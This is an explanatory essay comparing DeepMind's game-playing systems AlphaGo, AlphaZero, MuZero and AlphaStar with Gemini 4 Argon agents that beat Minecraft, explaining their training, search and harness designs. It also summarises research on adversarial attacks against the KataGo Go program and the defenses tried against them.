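# Gemini 4 Argon's Minecraft win compared with AlphaGo and AlphaStar

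## The three games and the two kinds of system

Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, trained AlphaGo and AlphaStar to play one game each. AlphaGo learned the board game Go and in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players. AlphaStar learned the video game StarCraft II and in 2019 reached Grandmaster, the highest league of human players. Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, is a general-purpose large language model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense. In October 2026 DeepMind reported that four agents running Argon had defeated the Ender Dragon, which counts as finishing the video game Minecraft. The researchers gave the agents a goal and a way to run code in the game, and the agents wrote the programs that played it.

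The three results suggest a shift from programs trained only on one game to a model for which a game is one task among many. How accurate that description is depends on what each game requires and what each system had before it started playing.

DeepMind's Minecraft paper, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), compares its agents with earlier Minecraft programs and cites neither AlphaGo nor AlphaStar. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), a history of DeepMind's games research, places AlphaGo and AlphaStar in one lineage, but it came out in August, before the Minecraft paper. Comparing all three therefore requires separate papers about different games, with different measures of success.

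### What the games ask of a player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Both see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the game ends with a winner. The rules determine exactly which board results from each move, so a program can try out a move before committing to it. In principle it could follow every line of play to the end and pick the best one, but there are far too many to follow. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, which makes roughly 250 to the power of 150 possible games, a number with 360 digits. The same calculation for chess, with 35 moves per position and 80 moves per game, gives a number with 124 digits. A Go player, human or machine,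 therefore has to judge positions without being able to calculate all their consequences.

Unlike Go, StarCraft II hides part of the map and has no turns. In a one-on-one match, each player gathers minerals and gas, constructs buildings that produce units, assembles an army, and tries to win by destroying all of the opponent's buildings (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, *StarCraft II*, 2017). A match lasts between a few minutes and an hour. At its fast setting, the game updates 22.4 times a second, whether or not the players act. Players can typically see only the parts of the map where they have units. A "fog of war" covers the rest, so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. A player who doesn't scout may discover an enemy air force only when it arrives, too late to prepare. Early choices can also take time to have an effect, because units built in the first minutes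 may not prove their worth until the armies meet.

A StarCraft player also has far more possible actions at any moment than a Go player, who has about 250. The 2017 paper put the number at about 10^8, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) put it at about 10^26 for AlphaStar. The second figure is larger because each action in AlphaStar's interface specified more: what to do, which of the player's units should do it, where, and when to act next. The counts therefore depend on the interface as well as the game, and one should not read too much into the exponent. But both are too large for a program to list its options and weigh them one at a time, as it can in Go.

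Minecraft has no opponent to outplay. The software generates a new landscape for each game, with terrain that *Optimus-1* (2024), a paper on an earlier Minecraft agent, describes as infinite. The player digs up materials, turns them into tools and builds things, with no set goal. *MineDojo* (2022), which introduced a large set of Minecraft tasks for testing AI, notes that many people skip the Ender Dragon, but that killing it is what "beating the game" traditionally means. It lists this task among its "moonshot" goals and starts the agent in a new world with empty hands.

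The dragon is hard because the chain of steps leading to it is long. A wooden pickaxe mines stone, a stone pickaxe mines iron, an iron pickaxe mines diamonds, and a diamond pickaxe mines obsidian, the rock that frames a portal to a second dimension, the Nether. There the player must kill creatures called blazes for their rods. Other creatures, Endermen, drop pearls. The player combines the pearls with powder from the rods to make Eyes of Ender, which point the way to an underground stronghold and open its portal to a third dimension, the End, where the dragon lives. Faldor and colleagues divide this chain into thirteen dependent steps. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), another paper on Minecraft agents, counts 24 milestones in the same chain and adds that a player need not reach them strictly in order.

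Minecraft's monsters attack the player, and a death can scatter hours of collected goods, but no monster studies the player's plan and counters it as a StarCraft opponent would. Anyone can look up the steps for winning, which are the same in every world except for the locations. A player who knows the steps still has to find those locations, survive, and carry out the plan over many hours, which is a different kind of difficulty from out-thinking Lee Sedol.

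### How a program learns one game

AlphaGo and AlphaStar are specialist systems, meaning that each was trained to play one game. Each consists mainly of neural networks, whose behavior depends on their parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Game-specific training adjusts these parameters using data or practice from a game to make the model better at it.

The simplest form is imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict the actions recorded in human play. Suppose an expert in a recorded Go game placed a stone in the upper right corner. The network is given the position and assigns that move a probability of 5 percent. Training adjusts the parameters to raise that probability slightly, then moves on to the next position. After enough positions, the network makes reasonable moves even in positions that no one has ever played. However, it has learned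 which moves experts tend to play, and those aren't always the moves most likely to win.

Reinforcement learning trains a program directly to win. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to make highly rewarded actions more likely. In AlphaGo the reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 before the end of the game. The calculation is close to imitation. Silver and colleagues use the same adjustment towards the move played but multiply it by the result, so a loss pushes the network away from the moves it made. Every move in a game, good or bad, gets the same reward, so the good moves stand out only over very many games.

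Giving rewards along the way can ease this problem. The 2017 StarCraft paper offers researchers a running score that rises as a player mines resources and falls when units die. This score gives a program feedback at every step, but it only partly tracks who will win, so the program may learn to collect points when it should attack. Even with intermediate rewards, learning by trial and error can be very slow when the goal requires a long chain of steps. In Minecraft, a program called Dreamer received such rewards on the path to a diamond, but Scientific American reported that it took around nine days of continuous play to find at least one, while expert human players need 20 to 30 minutes.

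Self-play is reinforcement learning against copies or earlier versions of oneself. AlphaGo's network, for instance, played against a randomly chosen past version of itself. Self-play supplies as many games as the computers can run, against an opponent of roughly the right strength. A known weakness is that a player can keep beating its latest self without getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that starts with rock learns to beat it with paper, then beats paper with scissors, then returns to rock. StarCraft strategies form similar cycles, and AlphaStar's designers had to deal with them. Self-play has no obvious use against Minecraft's Ender Dragon, because there is no second player to copy.

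The networks come in two types. A policy network gives a probability to each possible action, such as 30 percent for one corner, 12 percent for another, and close to zero for most of the board. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position as a single number. The two types correspond to an old division of labor in game programs. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes this division as one between a search function that looks ahead, much as human players do in their heads, and an evaluation function that scores the positions the search reaches.

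AlphaGo's policy network narrows its search, and its value network shortens it. For example, looking four moves ahead in Go means considering 250 × 250 × 250 × 250 sequences, nearly four billion. If the policy network picks out five moves worth considering at each turn, 625 sequences remain. The value network then scores the positions at the end of those sequences, so the program doesn't have to play on to the end of the game to find out who would win. AlphaGo's actual search is less rigid than this example, but the networks reduce it in the same way.

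### A general model, its loop and its harness

A general model such as Argon gets its parameters from broad data, much of it text and code, and people then use the same parameters for many purposes. The same model can draft a contract, fix a program and explain how to make a Nether portal without retraining. It may already know a good deal about a game, and very likely does if the game is popular. As early as 2022, *MineDojo* used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to write step-by-step guidance for some of its Minecraft tasks, such as sailing a boat with a sheep on board.

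A language model may know how to play a game, but on its own it only produces output for someone else to read. To play, it has to become an agent, a program that repeatedly observes and acts in pursuit of a goal. In the Minecraft run, an agent acted by writing a short JavaScript program, for example one that walks to a given spot and mines all the iron ore within 16 blocks. After the program ran in the game, the agent received text giving the player's position, health and inventory, or the error that had stopped the program, and used it to write the next one.

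By this definition AlphaGo and AlphaStar are agents too. One action is a stone for AlphaGo, a command to some units for AlphaStar, and, for an Argon agent, a whole program that may walk, dig and craft before it returns. The loops also differ in tempo. Faldor and colleagues report that each Argon player had a program running only about 40 percent of the time and spent the rest reading, thinking and writing. These pauses usually do little harm in Minecraft, but a StarCraft opponent would probably take advantage of them.

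The harness is the software that connects the model to the game and gives the model its observations, tools and memory. When an Argon agent wrote a program, the harness sent it to the game server, waited up to 60 seconds unless the agent had chosen another limit, and returned whatever the program printed. Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that lets programs read the Minecraft world and control a player, handled the game's end of the connection. It can report what a player is carrying and execute a command to dig or attack, but the agents had to decide what to do.

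### Three meanings of "not trained for the game"

Faldor and colleagues describe their agents as general-purpose and "not built for Minecraft". The paraphrase "not trained for the game" can mean at least three things, and a system can fit one of those meanings but not another.

It can mean that the system never practiced, that is, no part of its training consisted of playing the game and adjusting its parameters to the outcome. AlphaGo and AlphaStar don't meet this definition, because they became strong through practice. The Argon agents seem to meet it. Faldor and colleagues distinguish them from earlier systems that learned from large amounts of gameplay, and say that the successful run was the first one they launched. The agents did improve during the run, but they stored what they learned in written notes and reusable code. However, the paper does not itemize Argon's training, so the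 conclusion that it never practiced rests on the paper's description of the model as a general one.

The phrase can also mean that the system had no prior knowledge of the game, whether from human matches, guides or any other source. In this sense the ranking reverses, and some specialist systems have a better claim than Argon to have started from nothing. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned entirely from self-play, without human games. Its descendant MuZero did not even know the rules at the start, as Moufarek and Bolton recount. Both practiced a great deal. Argon already knew a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data, according to Faldor and colleagues, who add that the run does not test whether the model can play a game it has never seen.

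Finally, the phrase can mean that no one built tools for the game. DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, had no game-specific engineering, although it did practice. Many language-model agents for Minecraft don't practice but do get game-specific tools. *VoyagerVision* (2025) reproduces a prompt that gives the model working Minecraft programs and instructs it to reuse them as much as possible, for example by calling a ready-made function to mine a block instead of the library's basic digging command. The Argon agents got no such helpers, and no curriculum or route. They did get Mineflayer and a plugin that plans a path around obstacles, both written specifically for Minecraft, while a player without such tools has to find the way by looking at a screen. So the agents had tools made for Minecraft, although the researchers added none for beating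 it.

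## AlphaGo and its successors: programs trained for Go

AlphaGo was built far more specifically for Go than the Argon agents were for Minecraft. DeepMind's researchers gave it the rules of Go, a large collection of human games and a description of the board that drew on Go players' knowledge, and they trained its networks only to play Go. In later programs they removed first the human games, then the restriction to Go, and finally the rules, and the programs grew stronger. But each one still had to train on a game before it could play that game well.

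### From human games to self-play

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo in stages, beginning with imitation learning. A 13-layer policy network learned to predict the human's move in about 30 million positions from 160,000 games, played by highly ranked players on the KGS Go Server, a website where people play Go. On positions held back from training, the network's first choice was the human's move 57.0 percent of the time. The best result from any other research group was 44.4 percent.

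Besides the positions of the stones, the researchers gave the network facts about each point on the board that a Go player would look for, such as how many stones a move there would capture and whether it would succeed in a "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board. These facts improved the network's accuracy only slightly. When it received only the stones and the recent moves, its accuracy fell to 55.7 percent.

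This network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, too slow for playing thousands of games to the end during a single turn. The researchers therefore trained a second, much cruder policy based only on small patterns of stones. It predicted the human's move only 24.2 percent of the time but took 2 microseconds, 1,500 times faster. AlphaGo used it for rollouts, quick games played from a given position to the end to see who wins.

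Next, a copy of the policy network improved through self-play, playing about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. This took one day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most neural networks run. The imitation stage had taken three weeks on the same number. The new network won more than 80 percent of its games against the network it started from. It also won 85 percent against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move and the network did not look ahead. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11 percent against Pachi.

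The last stage produced the value network. The researchers first trained it on positions from the human games, each labeled with the game's result. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and carry the same label, so the network could memorize how particular games ended. Its error was about twice as large on games it had not seen (0.37) as on the games it had trained on (0.19). The researchers then generated 30 million games with the policy networks and trained the value network on one position from each, which made the two errors nearly equal (0.234 on unseen games and 0.226 on training games). The human games therefore shaped AlphaGo's evaluation of positions only indirectly, through the policy networks that played the generated games.

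### How the search picks a move

In a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends most of its computation on promising continuations. The program built a tree whose root was the current position and whose branches were moves. For each move it stored three numbers. P was the probability the policy network gave the move. N was the number of times the search had tried it, also called its visits. Q was the average result of those tries, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

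The search runs many simulations, and each one begins at the root and walks down the tree. At every position it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves available there and c is a constant. Q favors moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. A larger c means more exploration.

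Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried two moves. Move A has P = 0.6, Q = 0.50 and 9 visits, and move B has P = 0.3, Q = 0.52 and 2 visits. There have been 11 visits in all, and the square root of 11 is about 3.32. A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 3.32 / 10, or about 0.70. B scores 0.52 + 0.3 × 3.32 / 3, or about 0.85. The search tries B next, even though the policy network rates A twice as likely, mostly because it has looked at B so little. (AlphaGo's match version used c = 5, so it explored more than this example suggests.)

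The walk ends when it reaches a position at the edge of the tree. If the search has come this way often enough, about 40 times in AlphaGo's case, it adds the next position to the tree, and the policy network supplies a P for each move there. AlphaGo then evaluates the position at the edge in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a rollout with the fast policy gives a result z, which is +1 or −1. The program mixes them:

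V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

AlphaGo used λ = 0.5, which weights the value network and the rollout equally. If the value network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss (−1), V is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3.

Finally, the search passes V back up the path and updates the visit count and average value of every move on it. In the example, B now has three visits, and its Q falls from 0.52 to about 0.25. Its score drops to about 0.51, while A's is 0.71, so the next simulation returns to A. A single rollout is unreliable because the fast policy plays badly, but the averages become more reliable over thousands of simulations. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the highest Q, because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck.

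Silver and colleagues found that the weaker imitation network supplied better values of P than the self-play network. They suggest that this is because human players spread their choices over several promising moves, which gives a search alternatives to compare, whereas self-play trains a network to settle on the single best move. A value network judged positions better, however, when it was trained on the self-play network's games than on the imitation network's.

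The researchers also measured what each part contributed, using the Elo scale, on which a lead of 230 points corresponds to a 79 percent chance of winning. The full program, running on one machine, was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,177 without rollouts and to 2,416 without the value network. The policy network playing without search was rated only 1,517, well below Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program rated 1,929. Imitating experts was therefore not enough to beat existing programs, and much of AlphaGo's strength came from search during the game.

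### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, running on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, won 494 of 495 games against five other Go programs, with each side taking about 5 seconds per move. It won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone when that program started with four extra stones. A larger version ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs across many machines and won 77 percent of its games against the single-machine version.

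In October 2015 this larger version played Fan Hui, a professional who had won the previous three European championships. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. The two also played five informal games with much less thinking time, and Fan Hui won two of those.

Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo changed before it played him. DeepMind enlarged the networks and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo had played using its search, instead of games played by the policy network alone. AlphaGo then used the improved value network to play the next set of games, and the researchers repeated this cycle several times. The program ran on 48 tensor processing units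 (TPUs), chips that Google designs for neural networks. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, with two hours of thinking time per player and three extra one-minute periods.

At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", placing a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, where professionals did not expect it. Lee studied the board for 12 minutes before answering, according to a textbook published by Manning. A policy network trained on human games gives an unusual move a low P, but under the search rule the move can still gather visits if the positions after it keep scoring well. Those scores came partly from a value network trained on self-play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, treats the move as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce knowledge that human play does not contain.

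Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo responded badly to his surprising move 78. Five games are too few to estimate how often a human could have found such weaknesses. By January 2017 a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

### Learning without human games

When DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, it explained that human expertise can be expensive or unreliable, and that for some problems none exists. The program began self-play with random parameters and random moves. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. It received the stones on the board, their recent history and whose turn it was, without the extra facts about captures and ladders. The search worked almost as before but used no rollouts, so the network alone evaluated positions.

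The main change was to put the search inside the training loop. In each position of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. It turned the visit counts into a probability for each move and chose its move accordingly. These probabilities usually favored stronger moves than the network had proposed before the search. The network could therefore improve by learning to predict what its own search would conclude. A better network then made the next search stronger, and so on. Training adjusted the parameters to reduce this loss:

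l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it. The list π contains the move probabilities from the search, and p contains those from the network. The middle term multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the matching network probability and adds up the products. The last term penalizes large values of the network's parameters, θ, to keep the network from memorizing its training games. Its constant c is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the c in the search rule.

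Suppose the network predicts v = 0.2 and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and it shrinks as the prediction approaches 1. Suppose the network also gave two moves 50 percent each, and the search settled on 70 and 30 percent. The middle term is then 0.69. If the network had given the moves 70 and 30 percent, the term would have been 0.61, the lowest it can be for that position. Training therefore pushes the network toward the search's percentages, without using any human judgment of the moves.

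To avoid training on games by a network that had become worse, the researchers also had each new version play 400 games against the best one so far. The new version took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55 percent of these matches.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After the three days, the two programs played 100 games under the conditions of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won all of them. It ran on 4 TPUs, while the older version used 48. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. The table below compares this network with its predecessors. The ratings come from games at 5 seconds per move.

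| Version | Human games in training | Chips used in play | Elo rating | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

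The 100–0 score was due partly to AlphaGo Zero's better network, not just to the absence of human games. In a separate test on identical training data, a more modern design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A fairer test trained the same design twice, once by self-play and once by imitating human games. The imitation version was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play version overtook it in strength within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the rollouts and hand-designed inputs. It lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero. Human games were evidently not necessary, and there is little sign that they helped in the long run.

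AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences common among professionals, and later preferred variations that they had not known. It mastered ladders only late in its training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

### One learning method, a new network for each game

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero: the complete rules, including how to score a finished game; the fact that the board is a 19 by 19 grid; and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. Anyone applying the method to another board game would have to replace these items.

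AlphaZero, which followed within months, did this for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. The rules changed with the game, and the program could no longer treat rotated boards as equivalent, because chess pawns move in only one direction. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading program that judged positions by a method people had designed, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, VentureBeat reported. It also examined far fewer positions, about a thousandth as many as such hand-designed programs, according to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

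AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out what position each move led to. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn to predict this. One part of its network turned the current position into a list of numbers, and another predicted how these numbers would change after a given move. A third part used the numbers to produce a policy and a value, as in AlphaGo Zero, and the search ran on these predictions. Training compared the predicted rewards, values and moves with what happened in real games. The numbers did not have to describe the board in a way a person could read, as long as the predictions were correct. Learning to predict the results of moves also let MuZero play Atari video games, where it had no rules to search with.

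The word "general" therefore applies to the learning method in these programs, since each trained network was good at only one game. AlphaZero's chess parameters were no use for shogi, and for each new game the researchers started again from random parameters and had the program play a very large number of games.

### Attacks on KataGo

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not test it for weaknesses. They could test KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2019 that learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did. Many professionals use KataGo to analyze their games, and its best networks are much stronger than any human player.

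*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program, the adversary, trained solely to beat KataGo. The training resembled self-play, except that the opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo, so only the adversary learned. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning, because a program that loses every game has little to learn from.

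The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. KataGo, playing without search, would pass when it seemed to have won, even with some of the adversary's stones still in its territory. Human players would agree that those stones were lost and remove them. Under the computer rules KataGo used, the stones remained and kept the territory around them from counting, so when the adversary passed too, the game ended and KataGo lost. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games this way, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. This result could be dismissed as a quirk of the rules. The researchers blocked the method by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and trained a new adversary.

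The new adversary exploited a weakness in KataGo's play itself. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's value network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. People can easily see the danger and teach a novice to avoid it.

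This "cyclic" adversary won 97 percent of games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. With 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. More search helped only partly because it relied on a network that evaluated the ring incorrectly.

The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Many researchers had expected this rock-paper-scissors pattern to fade as Go programs got stronger.

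The adversary had unusual help, since it could consult KataGo's network as often as it liked and its training used about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's. But once the method had been found, people could use it without this help. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on KGS, with no computer assistance. The same player also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other people have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way. The original AlphaGo remains untested, though Wang and colleagues note that another team won 65 percent of games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move.

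The earlier results against professionals are still valid. They measured how well the programs play when both sides try to play good Go, which seldom produces these rings. Even after millions of such games, a program can badly misjudge positions that rarely occur in them.

### Attempts at a defense

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting some self-play games, at first 0.08 percent of them, from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary failed to win any of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

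In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense over a longer period and added two of their own. The table shows results against cyclic attacks, taken from both studies and from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the 2024 work. Each defended program faced an adversary trained against it or a closely related program, and the amount of computing varied, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defenses.

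| Program under attack | Defense | KataGo-style visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same, for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same, for longer | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
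| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Games against successive adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot take a stone back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo had trained under this rule from the start. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper search.

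The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo is still in training and added stronger networks in March and April 2026, but its announcements include no results against cyclic attacks, so whether the weakness survives in these networks is an open question. In ordinary play, KataGo is still well ahead of people. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes an official match that year in which Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, had two extra stones and a time advantage and won 2–1. The organizers wanted to show how much human players had learned from AI, so the match did not test KataGo's defenses against cyclic attacks.

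Practice from fixed positions prepares a program only for attacks that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore alternated over nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the new adversary won only 4 percent, so the repeated training did make attacks that use little computing harder.

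The other defense tested whether the weakness came from the network's design. AlphaGo and KataGo use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighborhoods of the board and so might have trouble following a chain of stones all the way around a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search, it played at the level of top humans, but it was also vulnerable to the ring attack. It even lost a few games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

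Self-play remains a possible cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely reach positions that both copies avoid, so its misjudgments of those positions may never be corrected. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train on took a lot. In their arms race, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. Both research teams suggest training against varied opponents as a possible remedy and cite AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained in a league of such opponents.

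## AlphaStar: a league of agents trained for StarCraft II

DeepMind built the league because the kind of self-play that worked in Go did not produce a strong StarCraft II player. Much like AlphaGo, AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. But the researchers had to drop AlphaGo's search and change how they chose the program's opponents, and they never eliminated the need for human games.

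### Why Go's method did not carry over

AlphaGo's search relied on complete information about the position and the result of each move, which a StarCraft program lacks. The fog of war hides most of what the opponent has, so a search would have to start from a guess, and the opponent keeps acting while the program calculates. With about 10^26 possible actions at each step, the search tree would also be far too wide. Vinyals and colleagues point out that search does badly when a program's model of the game is imperfect. AlphaStar avoids this difficulty by not searching. Its policy network picks every action directly, which is a demanding task, since in Go the policy network without search had been weaker than existing commercial programs.

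Learning by trial and error is harder too. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, and the program finds out whether it won only at the end. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units will handle aircraft clumsily at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would have to find a long, precise series of actions by chance before aircraft helped it win. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, called this a "needle in a haystack problem" in the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*.

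StarCraft strategies also beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent trained by plain self-play can keep learning and forgetting the same ones. The usual remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays all its earlier versions equally often. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019), which presented the final results, reported that even fictitious self-play had not been enough to produce strong agents.

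### How the network chooses an action

Like programs that use Mineflayer, AlphaStar works from game data rather than a picture of the screen. At each step it receives an overview map and a list of the units it can observe, with properties such as position and damage. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, relates the units on the list to one another. Another part of the network, an LSTM, carries information from one step to the next. If a scout finds an enemy factory and then dies, the LSTM can retain the information that the factory exists.

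The network then chooses the parts of its action one at a time, from the type of command to the moment of its next observation, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.4 to "attack", then 0.5 to a certain group of units, and then 0.1 to a certain target. The probability of the complete action is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.02. The network therefore only has to list the options for each part instead of all 10^26 actions.

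Vinyals and colleagues tested these design choices by adding them to the network step by step, training each version only by imitation, and playing it against the game's built-in "Elite" computer opponent. The simplest version won no games. The win rate rose to 7 percent when the network could choose when to act next, then to 36 percent with a component for picking units from a list, 71 percent with the transformer, and 87 percent with a better way of placing unit data on the map.

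The finished network had 139 million parameters and used 55 million of them during play. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of StarCraft's three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, because each race has its own units and buildings.

### Imitating 971,000 replays

The researchers started with 971,000 anonymized replays (recordings of human games) that Blizzard, StarCraft's developer, had released. The players were in the top 22 percent by match-making rating (MMR), Blizzard's equivalent of an Elo rating.

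Along with the game data, the network received a summary of the player's strategy, which Vinyals and colleagues call z. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, as well as the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. If z described an early air attack, for instance, the network learned to predict what a player preparing one would do. The researchers left z blank in 10 percent of cases, so the network also learned to play without it. They then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, which raised its win rate against the Elite opponent from 87 to 96 percent when both sides played Protoss.

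There was good reason to expect imitation to fail. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, explains that a network's small mistakes lead it into situations that no expert would have got into. The replays contain no examples of what to do there, so it makes more mistakes. If ε is the expected error at each step and T is the number of steps, the total error in the worst case grows in proportion to

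T² · ε

The square arises because a longer game has both more chances to make a mistake and more remaining steps that each mistake can spoil. A game twice as long can therefore go four times as badly. StarCraft games are so long that Irpan did not expect imitation to work at all, yet an early AlphaStar trained only by imitation reached about the level of the Gold league, the third of seven. The final version's imitation networks did better, with an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84 percent of human players.

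### Practice that keeps human strategies in play

Reinforcement learning started from these imitation networks. The reward was the result of the game, as in AlphaGo, but the researchers used human games in two further ways. They penalized the network when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games, they also gave it a strategy z drawn at random from human replays and rewarded it for following that strategy. The aim was to keep it practicing many kinds of play, including those it was not yet good at.

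The table shows how much each use of human data contributed. The ratings come from shorter training runs on a single map, with Protoss on both sides, and a program that never acts is rated 0. On AlphaStar's internal rating scale, a 400-point lead means a 73 percent chance of winning, so the ratings are not comparable with the Go ratings.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
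| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |
| *For comparison:* the game's "Very Easy" opponent | 418 |
| *For comparison:* the game's "Elite" opponent | 603 |

Without human data, AlphaStar did not reach the level of the weakest built-in opponent in the table. Practicing freely after imitation added only 84 points to imitation alone, while the penalty added another 380. The program needed both a good start and a way to keep it near human play while it practiced, which is nearly the reverse of what happened in Go. These were short runs, however, and a much longer one might do better without human games. Silver told the BBC that how to build an "AlphaStar Zero" was still an open research question.

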